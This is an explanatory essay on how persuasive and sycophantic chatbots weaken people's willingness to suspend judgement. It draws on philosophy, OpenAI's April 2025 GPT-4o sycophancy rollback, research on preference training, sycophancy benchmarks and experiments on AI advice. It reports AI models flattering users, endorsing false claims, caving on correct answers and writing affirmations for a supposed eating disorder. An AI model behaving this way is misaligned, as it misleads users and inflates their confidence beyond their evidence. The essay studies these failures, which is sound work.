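# How persuasive and agreeable AI chatbots affect people's willingness to suspend judgement

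## What suspending judgement is and why AI might weaken it

A person suspends judgement when they have considered a question but neither believe nor disbelieve an answer to it, because the evidence does not settle it. Judges ask jurors to do this until both sides have finished, and researchers expect it of each other while results are still coming in. Philosophers have argued about suspended judgement since the Greek sceptics of the third century BCE. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism*, these sceptics called themselves "those who suspend".

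Chatbots have made this old subject a practical concern. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and similar programs run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from an enormous quantity of text and use them to write replies. Two traits of those replies affect whether people leave questions open. Persuasiveness is how far a message moves people toward the position it argues for, whether or not that position is true. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy. Training on people's approval helps produce this tendency. The worry is that a persuasive answer ends a user's doubt too early, and that the doubt doesn't return because the chatbot keeps agreeing with the user.

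Suppose Ruth has had stomach aches for a month and wonders whether milk is causing them. The aches often come after breakfast, when she drinks milk, but they began the week she started working nights. A clinic can give her a breath test in ten days. For now, she leaves open whether milk is the cause.

### Disbelief, ignorance and a credence of 0.5

Disbelieving a claim settles the question as firmly as believing it does. If Ruth disbelieved that milk was the cause, she would have her answer and could cancel the test.

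Ruth's brother has never heard about the aches. He neither believes nor disbelieves that milk causes them, yet it would be odd to call him undecided. The philosopher Jane Friedman gives similar examples in *Suspended Judgment* (2013). Cavemen had not suspended judgement about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, and most people have never suspended judgement about whether Charles de Gaulle walked along the Seine on 24 July 1967, because the question never came up. So when a chatbot raises a question that is new to the user and answers it in the same paragraph, it gives the user a belief, perhaps a bad one, but it doesn't end a suspended judgement, because the user had never considered the question.

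A person can suspend judgement without having a credence of exactly 0.5. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Ruth may well put 0.6 on milk and still not have made up her mind. Friedman allows for this, since a person who suspends judgement may favour one side without having decided that it is true. A credence also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and counted 500 heads has a credence of about 0.5 in heads on the next toss, and another toss will barely change it. Ruth could be at 0.5 on almost no evidence, and a single week without milk might move her to 0.8 or 0.2.

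Some philosophers try to define suspension numerically. One proposal is that people suspend judgement when their credence falls in a middle band, say between a third and two thirds. Friedman rejects it, according to the blog essay *On the suspension of belief and disbelief*. A broader proposal counts every credence strictly between 0 and 1 as suspension. Friedman argued against it that rationality sometimes requires a credence of 0 and still permits suspension. *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) objects that her argument relies on two different notions of rationality and two kinds of missing evidence, and fails once they are separated. The dispute is technical and unresolved. In practice, it means that a slider running from 0 to 100 and a box marked "undecided" can give different results for the same person on the same day.

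### Two accounts of neutrality

Friedman argued in 2013 that suspending judgement is an attitude in its own right, a roughly neutral opinion on the matter. She reached this conclusion by rejecting accounts that define suspending as a lack of belief. If having no belief either way were enough, Ruth's brother would be suspending. If the person must also have considered the question, then someone who starts to think about it, gets interrupted and forgets it would count as having suspended, and in 2013 Friedman thought that wrong. Adding a refusal to believe doesn't help, because a person so afraid of spiders that she refuses every thought about them is not thereby agnostic about whether spiders see well. The last account requires the person to lack belief for an epistemic reason, meaning one that has to do with their evidence or knowledge, such as the reason that nobody can find out. Friedman's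 counterexample is a man who is agnostic about Martians because there is no way to know, and who is still agnostic when he hears that NASA has developed a test, even though his reason has gone. On her view, a definition that mentions unsettled evidence therefore describes how people usually come to suspend, and they can stay suspended after that reason has lapsed.

Suspending judgement avoids error no better than simply not believing, so it needs some other purpose. Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, ties it to inquiry, arguing that a person is suspending judgement on a question if and only if she is inquiring into it. Part of the case is that sentences such as "I know who won the election, but I'm curious about who won" sound wrong. That makes sense if being curious already includes suspending judgement, since knowing and suspending conflict. By inquiry Friedman means only having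 the question on one's agenda and being sensitive to information that bears on it, which doesn't require actively looking for evidence. *Suspension of Judgment Is a Question-Directed Attitude* (Friedman, 2024) takes curiosity as the model, since people can stay curious about something all their lives and never look it up. On this account Ruth could skip the breath test and still be suspending judgement, as long as she would take notice if she heard of a colleague with the same aches and the same night shifts.

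Matthew McGrath thinks philosophers have been using one name for several things. *Being Neutral* distinguishes suspension proper (putting off a judgement until some condition is met), agnosticism (having a middling level of confidence) and inquiry (aiming to find out). Ruth is doing all three, but a person can do one without the others. If the clinic closed and she lost interest, she might stay 60 per cent confident without waiting for anything. A juror who puts the question of the defendant's guilt out of her mind until the trial ends has put off judgement, perhaps without having any level of confidence. McGrath's best argument is that a reason for one may not be a reason for another. A better test coming in ten days gives Ruth an excellent reason to wait, but no reason to be 60 per cent confident instead of 80.

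Friedman replies that a person with no interest left in a question has dropped it and is no longer suspending. She has also given up her earlier verdict on the interrupted thinker, who on her present view was suspending from the moment the wondering began. (Avery Archer holds a third position: Archer, in *The Attitude of Agnosticism*, agrees that agnosticism is a questioning stance but takes its object to be a proposition, where Friedman takes it to be a question.)

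Whoever is right about the word, McGrath's division is more useful for reading experiments, because researchers measure its parts in different ways. A confidence slider measures agnosticism, and whether people click through to another source measures inquiry. Researchers usually measure suspended judgement by whether people withhold an answer, either by saying "I don't know" or by leaving a blank. This measure is imperfect, because a bored participant may leave a blank without having thought about the question, and an undecided participant may tick an answer because there is no penalty for guessing. A conversation with a chatbot could also change one of these without changing the others. If Ruth reports 0.6 both before and after the conversation, the slider will show no effect even if she cancels her test.

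### Balance, evidence and the cost of waiting

The best-known ancient method for reaching suspension comes from the Pyrrhonists, whose main surviving author is Sextus Empiricus, a Greek writer of the second or third century CE. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* explains that the Pyrrhonist can find an equal and opposing argument for every argument. This balance leads to suspension, which in turn leads to tranquillity. Button's *Against Pyrrhonian Equipollence*, a thesis critical of the method, calls producing this balance the most important part of the method.

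If a question stays open because the considerations on each side are balanced, then an adviser who supplies considerations on only one side will tend to close it. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot why milk might be giving her stomach aches and gets six reasons, all of them true. Her night shifts are still as good an explanation as they were before, but she has stopped thinking about them. McGrath reads several of Sextus's techniques as ways of resisting the temptation to judge, by building the case for the other side or recalling that experts disagree. An adviser who only agrees with people tempts them to judge and does neither of these things.

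The method's weakness is that a clever arguer can find an argument against almost any claim, and feeling that two sides are equally strong is poor evidence that they are. A Pyrrhonist who talked Ruth back into doubt after a clear breath test would not be helping her. The method therefore needs an account of when suspending judgement is the right response.

The strictest one comes from the English mathematician William Clifford. *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) tells of a shipowner who is about to send an old ship to sea full of emigrants. He doubts that she is sound, but an overhaul would be expensive, so he persuades himself that she is safe. The ship sinks with everyone on board. Clifford faults him for becoming sure "by stifling his doubts" instead of by patient investigation. In Clifford's view, he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because it is always wrong,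 for anyone, to believe something on insufficient evidence. Stifling his doubts took the shipowner some effort, and a sycophantic chatbot could have done much of that work for him.

McGrath adds reasons for waiting that don't depend on how strong the current evidence is. Someone comparing two insurance plans at midnight may have all the documents she needs and still be better off deciding in the morning, when she is less tired.

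The American philosopher and psychologist William James thought Clifford's rule was too strict. He argued in *The Will to Believe* (1897) that people aim both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that someone who cares only about avoiding errors will believe very little. Some choices are also forced, meaning that waiting amounts to taking one of the options, with its consequences. James held that people may let their feelings decide a forced choice if it is momentous, both options are real possibilities for them, and the intellect cannot settle the matter. This doesn't apply to Ruth, because a test can settle her question.

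The drawbacks of suspending judgement are also easy to exaggerate, because people can act on a possibility without believing it. If Ruth's throat swelled after breakfast, she ought to stop drinking milk that morning, and she could do so without knowing whether milk was responsible. James has a stronger case where the benefit depends on the belief itself, as when trusting a stranger makes a friendship possible.

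People can also suspend judgement too much. McGrath gives the example of a politician who declines to form a view on climate change so as not to upset donors, and Friedman describes a person who never stops double-checking what she already knows. So a drop in the number of people saying "I don't know" is not bad in itself. If a chatbot gives Ruth good grounds for believing that milk is the cause, she should believe it. It does harm only if she ends up more confident than her grounds justify. The standard for judging confidence is calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. For example, about 80 per cent of the things a well-calibrated person believes with 80 per cent confidence are true.

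### The argument

The case that AI weakens suspended judgement can be set out in six premises and a conclusion.

1. People often bring chatbots questions that their evidence does not settle, at times when waiting would cost them little. On those questions they ought to suspend judgement.
2. Chatbots usually answer such questions with a definite and persuasive reply.
3. Such a reply leads many users to believe an answer to a question they had left open, with more confidence than the chatbot's reliability justifies.
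4. Chatbots tend to agree with what a user already believes.
5. Users take this agreement for independent confirmation.
6. Users who think that someone has independently confirmed their belief are less likely to reopen the question when they meet a reason to.
7. Therefore chatbots make people less willing to suspend judgement where they ought to.

Premises 2 and 3 support the conclusion with an argument about persuasion, and premises 4 to 6 with one about agreement. Either argument would be enough without the other.

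On the persuasion route, Ruth starts out undecided. She describes her aches, and the chatbot clearly explains how some adults lose the ability to digest milk sugar, how soon the discomfort follows a meal, and why her breakfasts fit. She cancels the test, persuaded partly by the quality of the writing. In the opinion piece *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, Bailey (2025) argues that many readers take fluency as a proxy for truth. Merely having a chatbot available may be enough to stop people suspending judgement. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which the option of asking an AI nearly eliminated people's willingness to do so.

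The agreement route begins later, when Ruth has believed for months that milk is the cause and has given it up. Her aches continue, which ought to reopen the question. But when she tells the chatbot that her milk intolerance is playing up again, it sympathises and suggests that there may be hidden milk in her bread. That is possible, but it is also what she wanted to hear, and neither of them mentions her night shifts. In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that AI risks diminishing people's control over this stage, when they revise beliefs they already hold.

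Ruth's story combines the routes, because the chatbot first gives her the belief that it later protects. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes a similar sequence in three stages. A person adopts a belief because of what the system wrote, acts on it, and continues to reason and act in line with it long after the conversation. In the paper's example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, is sent to an expensive supermarket, keeps going back and slowly comes to think of themselves as the sort of person who shops there. The paper is conceptual, and the newcomer, like Ruth, is imaginary, but it does show why a single conversation may be too short to observe the effect.

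### Why agreement can pass for confirmation

An example with invented figures shows what goes wrong when a user mistakes agreement for a second opinion. Ruth's credence that milk is the cause is 0.6, so her odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. She asks a doctor who, whatever the patient thinks, blames milk in 80 per cent of the cases where it is the cause and in 20 per cent of those where it isn't. The doctor blames milk. That verdict is four times as likely if milk is the cause, so Ruth should multiply her odds by four. They become 6, and her credence rises to 6/7, or about 0.86.

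Now suppose she asks a chatbot that leans toward whatever the user suggests. When a user already suspects milk, the chatbot blames milk in 96 per cent of the cases where that is correct and in 80 per cent of the cases where it is not. This answer is only 1.2 times as likely if milk is to blame as if it is not, so her odds should go from 1.5 to 1.8, and her credence from 0.6 to about 0.64. If she gives this answer the same weight as the doctor's, her credence will rise to 0.86 instead. Among many people who made the same mistake from the same starting point, each would be 86 per cent sure, but only about 64 per cent would be right.

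Ruth's mistake is not realising that the answer came partly from her. The chatbot can still be useful, and an answer that agrees with her may well be true.

### Persuasion moves beliefs and agreement holds them still

Persuasion and agreement both leave fewer questions open, although they seem to work against each other because persuasion changes beliefs and agreement preserves them. Which effect a chatbot has depends largely on where the user starts. It can persuade an undecided user to settle on an answer, or agree with a user who has already settled on one and so make them less likely to reconsider.

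Persuasive and agreeable chatbots can also help people suspend judgement. A persuasive chatbot that argues against a user's firm belief may lead them to doubt something they had considered settled for years. Someone whose credence falls from 0.95 to 0.55 has been persuaded, and is now closer to suspending judgement. Agreement can also preserve doubt. If Ruth tells a sycophantic chatbot that she thinks it is too early to say, the agreeable reply is that she is right. The effect of persuasiveness and sycophancy on suspended judgement therefore depends on the user's prior belief (what they believed before the conversation, and how strongly) and on which side the chatbot takes. A study that reports only an average shift in opinion can hide movements in opposite directions.

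### What evidence each premise needs

The part of premise 1 that says people ought to leave some questions open rests on the arguments of Clifford and his critics, since experiments cannot establish what people ought to do. The factual part, that people bring many such questions to chatbots, needs evidence from records of real use, sorted by whether the evidence available to the user settled the question.

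To test premise 2, researchers can ask a default model questions that have no settled answer and count how often it abstains, either by declining to answer or by saying that it does not know. A default model is a chatbot as released, with no instruction to agree or disagree. Engineers have long been able to build abstention into simpler systems. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) discusses classifiers that sort tumours into malignant and benign, with a third output for cases where they select neither.

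Premise 3 is the hardest to test because it requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to receive AI advice or not, lets them answer "I don't know", and uses questions with known answers so that researchers can compare confidence with accuracy. Most persuasion studies have a different design. For instance, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) recorded which side participants took and how strongly they held it, before and after they read an AI's answer. Recording the two separately is useful, but when the only options are true and false, undecided participants can express doubt only by reporting a weakly held belief.

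Premise 4 is fairly easy to test by keeping the question fixed, varying the opinion the user expresses, and checking whether the answer changes to match it. Testing premise 5 requires finding out how much weight users give to an agreeing reply, and whether they give it less once they learn that the chatbot would also have agreed with the opposite view.

Researchers mostly have indirect measures for the remaining claim, about reopening questions. One is attitude extremity, the distance of a person's stated opinion from the midpoint of the scale. Another is certainty, how sure people say they are, which is separate because someone can be entirely certain of a moderate opinion. A rise in either is consistent with the agreement route but doesn't prove it, because a person who feels very sure may still read the other side when they come across it. A more direct test would be to give people a good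 reason to doubt what the chatbot had agreed with, then see whether they looked into it.

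## Why chatbots agree with users: the ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because the new version agreed with users too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI then published two accounts of the mistake, which describe how training can make a chatbot more agreeable.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a Bloomberg report of an exchange in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by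 changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Neither account includes how often the model agreed with users before and after the update, or what those users came to believe. The incident is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can strongly favour its users' views, but it doesn't show whether anyone stopped doubting as a result.

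### What OpenAI said had gone wrong

OpenAI published the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. ChatGPT users can give a reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and OpenAI uses those clicks in training. A click records how someone feels on reading the reply, which may differ from what they think of the advice a month later.

In its second, more specific account, dated 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial individually, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, a score that the model is trained to increase. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It had also seen memory make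 sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with the changes removed one at a time.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Automated tests gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. A few expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on users' approval, and the model's answers were already too geared towards winning that approval. Experiments on political conversations also find that users tend to prefer chatbots that agree with them. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests and allow behaviour problems to block a launch.

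### How training on approval rewards agreement

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it on example conversations with good answers, written by people or existing models. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to answer questions.

Next, people compare answers. They read two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. Nobody could judge the millions of replies that training requires, so developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people would pick. The reward model gives each reply a score, *r*. In the usual design, the predicted probability that people prefer reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the scores:

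P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

Suppose Ruth writes that she thinks milk is causing her stomach aches. One reply agrees and explains why. Another points out that her night shifts could explain the aches equally well. If 55 raters in 100 prefer the agreeing reply, the reward model will score it about 0.2 higher. Reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot toward whichever reply scores higher, so with enough training it could agree with nearly everyone in Ruth's position, even though only a slight majority of raters preferred agreement. Developers usually limit how much reinforcement learning can change a model, and raters also reward accuracy and clarity, so the effect in a real product depends on what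 else earns a high score.

The usual source for the claim that raters favour agreement is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected, and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which reply people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. People also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

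Sharma and colleagues also examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They gave it 266 common misconceptions, each with a persuasive reply that endorsed the mistake and a reply that corrected it. When the correction only said that the user was wrong, the reward model scored the endorsement higher 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher in 45 per cent of cases. The researchers had selected the endorsements for high scores from thousands of drafts, so this is close to a worst case. It still shows that a reply that is both persuasive and agreeable can score higher than a plain correction, even when it is false.

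Their most relevant result for suspended judgement comes from a test of five chatbots of that period. When the user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", the chatbots became less accurate, by up to 27 per cent for Llama 2. A person who says this may well be suspending judgement while leaning one way, as Ruth does at 0.6. If the chatbot repeats that leaning as its answer, it gives them a poor reason to stop suspending judgement.

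### How much of the tendency comes from approval

Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and inferred that earlier stages of training had probably contributed. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on each model, for nine comparisons in all. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they would be after preference training, the next stage. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

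The preference data may also be less biased than the standard account assumes. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human choices, including the Anthropic one. In the Anthropic data, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points, with ties in the rest. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare models, and only 1.5 points in a dataset from annotators in five countries. It was often largest where the user was right. Even if raters choose agreeing replies because those replies are correct, a reward model trained on their choices could learn to score agreement highly in general.

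These findings are strong evidence against approval training creating sycophancy from nothing. They are weaker evidence about GPT-4o, which had been through the early stages long before April 2025 and became noticeably more agreeable only when OpenAI changed the later stages. The open models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and their developers had not trained them on live clicks from users. The stages are also not fully separate, because some fine-tuning examples come from existing chatbots. Before anyone rates its answers, a new model may therefore pick up a habit that an older one learned through approval training.

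Models most likely learn to agree early in training, and approval training then strengthens or restrains the tendency depending on what it rewards. This fits OpenAI's remark that its main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy, and the finding that some of the open models became less sycophantic in later training.

The information a chatbot receives along with a question also affects how readily it agrees. In a test of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points, although the models themselves were unchanged. This makes OpenAI's suspicion about memory more plausible and suggests that a chatbot that has a lot of information about its user may be a worse source of second opinions.

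### Why the measured rates differ so much

Published rates of sycophancy range from under 0.1 per cent to over 60 per cent, but researchers tested different models and counted different things as sycophancy.

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) reported sycophantic behaviour in 58.2 per cent of cases. They put mathematical and medical questions to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then disputed the answers in four increasingly forceful ways, from plain contradiction to an invented citation. They counted any change in correctness after a rebuttal as sycophancy. The model went from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5 per cent of cases, and from right to wrong in 14.7 per cent. In about three quarters of the cases counted as sycophantic, then, the model ended up with the correct answer. *FIGS* (2026), which presents a rival test, objects that this definition puts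 caving in and accepting a valid correction under the same label. The objection is sound, although a model that drops a wrong answer merely because someone contradicted it would probably have dropped a right one as well.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven small open models on multiple-choice exam questions, each with a line such as "I believe the right answer is B", where the user's choice was always wrong. The models chose the user's letter 63.7 per cent of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent, and the paper counted each match as sycophantic. But the models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't express doubt, and a model that guessed at random would match the user a quarter of the time. Three of the seven (Pythia, OPT and Falcon) were text predictors that had never had approval training, and Falcon was the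 most agreeable in the tests where users described their expertise. Some of the agreement may just be models repeating a letter they had just seen.

The low figures come from a study by Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona, reported in November in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026). The researchers wrote 100 false statements and repeated each one 50 times within a conversation, which produced 5,000 replies per model. They counted replies that affirmed the statement, or that rejected it but added another significant falsehood. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave four such replies (0.08 per cent), while ChatGPT 3.5 gave them 12.3 per cent of the time. Many of the statements were easy to reject ("Cheese is green"), and a model that rejected a statement 49 times and affirmed it on the fiftieth would score only 2 per cent for that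 conversation. The average also doesn't show that ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed more statements with repetition, from 3 of the 100 at the first attempt to 18 by the last.

Smaller choices in test design can matter as much. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found medical sycophancy in about 2 to 3 per cent of single-message tests and 6 to 9 per cent of longer exchanges. Adding fake sources to the user's claim made models more likely to agree in single messages but less likely in longer conversations. In the Arizona study, Gemini 1.5 Pro affirmed repeated falsehoods in only 3.1 per cent of its replies. Yet RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes an audit of chatbots' answers about popular films and novels, in which Gemini accepted falsehoods nearly half the time after a subtle nudge.

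Rankings also change with the test. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested in SycEval but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which tests whether personal advice protects the user's self-image. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed about which behaviours count as sycophancy. The choice of test therefore matters when a company reports progress. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had changed GPT-5 to reduce sycophancy, yet the model remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Both can be true, because a model may stop endorsing false claims and still tell people that they handled a quarrel well.

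SycEval, the exam-question study and the Arizona study all tested models that have since been replaced, so their percentages are a poor guide to a chatbot in December 2026. More recent tests suggest that the problem persists. For a report launched in November 2026, UNESCO and University College London challenged correct answers about climate from 15 models. According to *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026), all 15 gave up a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. The report gives no results by model for this experiment, so Illingworth ran 27 similar conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only ChatGPT gave way, after Illingworth claimed to be a scientist, but 27 conversations are too few to rank the three.

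### When agreement is the right answer

Users are often right, and a chatbot that contradicted them just to be independent would be unhelpful. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't prove that a chatbot is sycophantic. A better measure is how much that rate falls when users are wrong.

Researchers can test this by using questions with known answers and having the user suggest the right answer in some trials and a wrong one in others. Sinha, in *SycoBench-600*, calls the ability to accept right suggestions while resisting wrong ones "correction selectivity". Two chatbots could differ in this ability even if each agreed with 60 per cent of suggestions, half of which were right. One might agree with 90 per cent of the right suggestions and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, so its agreement, like the doctor's verdict in the earlier example, would give Ruth a good reason to become more confident.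 The other might agree with 60 per cent of each, so Ruth would learn nothing from its agreement about whether she was right.

Users would learn nothing from the second chatbot's agreement even if they were usually right. If 80 per cent of their suggestions were correct, its agreement would be correct 80 per cent of the time too, and it would look reliable.

A model may also change its answer because it treats any claim in the prompt as information, whoever made it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) sets out a way to check this by keeping the false claim fixed and varying its source. Wang and colleagues had already made a version of this comparison, in which Llama 3.1 chose the wrong answer 49 per cent of the time when a self-described beginner stated it with "I believe", and 24 per cent when the prompt attributed the belief to a beginner other than the user. So the model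 responded partly to the claim and partly to the user being the one who made it. Calling the user an expert instead of a beginner made little difference, which is hard to explain if the model was weighing the user's opinion as evidence.

All of these methods need a right answer, but the questions on which people ought to suspend judgement have no established answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues come closest to covering such questions. Their automated grader labels the user's claim, then judges whether the reply should have challenged it. One label, "contested", is for claims with substantial evidence or expert opinion on both sides. The grader matched the majority verdict of human labellers on 92 per cent of 299 examples. On contested factual claims, people preferred the more agreeable reply by a margin of 9.8 points in the Anthropic data, 7.8 in Chatbot Arena and 1.1 in the five-country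 dataset. On contested moral claims, the margins were 14.7, 19.6 and 3.3. Raters therefore leaned toward agreement where a balanced answer would be most appropriate, though how far depended heavily on who they were and what the researchers had asked them to do.

Other tests on open questions exclude balanced answers. In one that Yang and colleagues used, the user describes their views on politics, philosophy or AI research, then asks the model to choose between two positions. The finished models sided with the user in 92 to 94 per cent of the replies that reached a clear conclusion, and the researchers discarded the rest. A chatbot that reached no clear conclusion on nine questions in ten and sided with the user on the tenth would therefore score 100 per cent.

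## Access to AI answers and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Few experiments on AI advice let people leave a question blank and count how often they do. Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro ran five and reported them in July 2026 in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In four of the five, people working alone withheld answers to about a third or more of the questions. People with access to an AI's answers withheld between 1 and 8 per cent.

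The effect is large and appeared every time. How much it shows about suspended judgement depends on whether participants believed the answers they typed and whether they had good reason to trust the AI.

### Six questions about films

The experiments had 3,132 participants in total and used the same six questions, all about small visual details in films. One was about the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and another was about the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that people rarely write about online, because language models have little text to learn them from and tend to invent an answer. If the AI had usually been right, copying it would have saved people effort and improved their scores, which would be hard to call a loss.

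The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or with an AI assistant. The assistant was StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash model, though participants never saw its name. In Study 1a it answered live and failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. From Study 1b onwards, participants saw one of three stored answers that the model had produced in Study 1a. These answers were short and definite, and often included an invented detail. One said that Monica drives an Alfa Romeo and is played by Monica Bellucci, but the actress is Paola Cortellesi. In Studies 1a to 3, participants chose whether to ask the AI. In Study 4, its answer appeared automatically beside every question, much as AI summaries appear above search results.

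Two of the researchers sorted the responses by hand. They counted blanks, "I don't know" and random typing as withholding, and any attempt at an answer, even a hesitant "green?", as an answer. In Studies 2 to 4, half the participants won or lost money depending on their answers.

| Study | Money at stake | Withheld, no AI | Withheld, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
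| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The accuracy figures cover all six questions, so leaving a question blank lowers them as much as answering it wrongly. Across all participants who had no money at stake, those working alone answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and those with AI answered 9.2 per cent correctly.

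That 9.2 per cent is about what someone would score by copying the stored answers. The paper describes these answers as incorrect, but its marking scheme accepted "green" for the turtle, which was one of the three stored answers to that question. It also accepted "white" for the football shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and one stored answer described white shirts with blue trim. A participant who copied everything would have scored between 6 and 11 per cent on average, depending on how much of the shirt answer they typed. Participants with nothing at stake seem to have added very little of their own.

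Only Study 2 measured confidence, asking participants after every question how confident they were, from 0 to 100. Without money at stake, people working alone averaged 29.6 and people with AI averaged 75.9. If the scale is read as a percentage, which is a rough comparison, people working alone were well calibrated, since they were right 28 per cent of the time. People with AI were right 10 per cent of the time. Withheld answers explain little of the gap in confidence. Even if everyone who withheld an answer reported zero confidence, people working alone would have averaged only about 36 on the questions they answered.

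The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports this rise in confidence alongside a fall in withholding from 44 to 3 per cent, but the two results come from different experiments. In Study 2, which asked about confidence, withholding fell from 17 to 1 per cent. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the confidence question encouraged people to guess, and they dropped it from the later studies. If they are right, the question removed about half the withholding among people working alone, so the exact rates mean less than the difference between the groups.

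### What a wrong answer cost

The participants with money at stake gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by withholding. If *p* is the probability that an answer is right, its expected value in cents is:

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

This is positive only when *p* is above 0.5. A person who is 40 per cent confident should expect to lose 2 cents by answering, and a person who is 75 per cent confident should expect to gain 5. Anyone who thinks their answer is more likely wrong than right should leave the box blank. (Developers can apply a similar scoring rule to chatbots, to reward them for abstaining.)

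Study 3 reminded participants at every question that a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong answer lost 10 cents and a blank earned nothing. Participants with AI withheld 7.8 per cent of their answers, got 16.0 per cent of the questions right and got 76.2 per cent wrong. They lost an average of about 6 cents per question, or 36 cents over six questions. Those working alone withheld 40.7 per cent, got 26.9 per cent right and got 32.4 per cent wrong. They lost about half a cent per question, or 3 cents in total. On average, both groups would have done better by leaving every answer blank.

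Of the questions they chose to answer, people working alone got 45 per cent right, which is nearly enough to break even, while people with AI got 17 per cent right.

### The prediction that failed

Before running Studies 2 to 4, Marcoccia and colleagues registered their predictions that money would make people withhold more often and that AI would weaken this effect. They expected a fluent answer to tempt people regardless of the money at stake.

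The second part failed in all three studies. In Study 3, money raised withholding by 9 percentage points among people working alone and by 6 points among people with AI, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95 per cent interval for this difference runs from AI weakening the effect of money by about 11 points to AI strengthening it by about 5, so AI may weaken the effect moderately. AI doesn't remove the effect, because money clearly increased withholding among people with AI in both Study 3 and Study 4.

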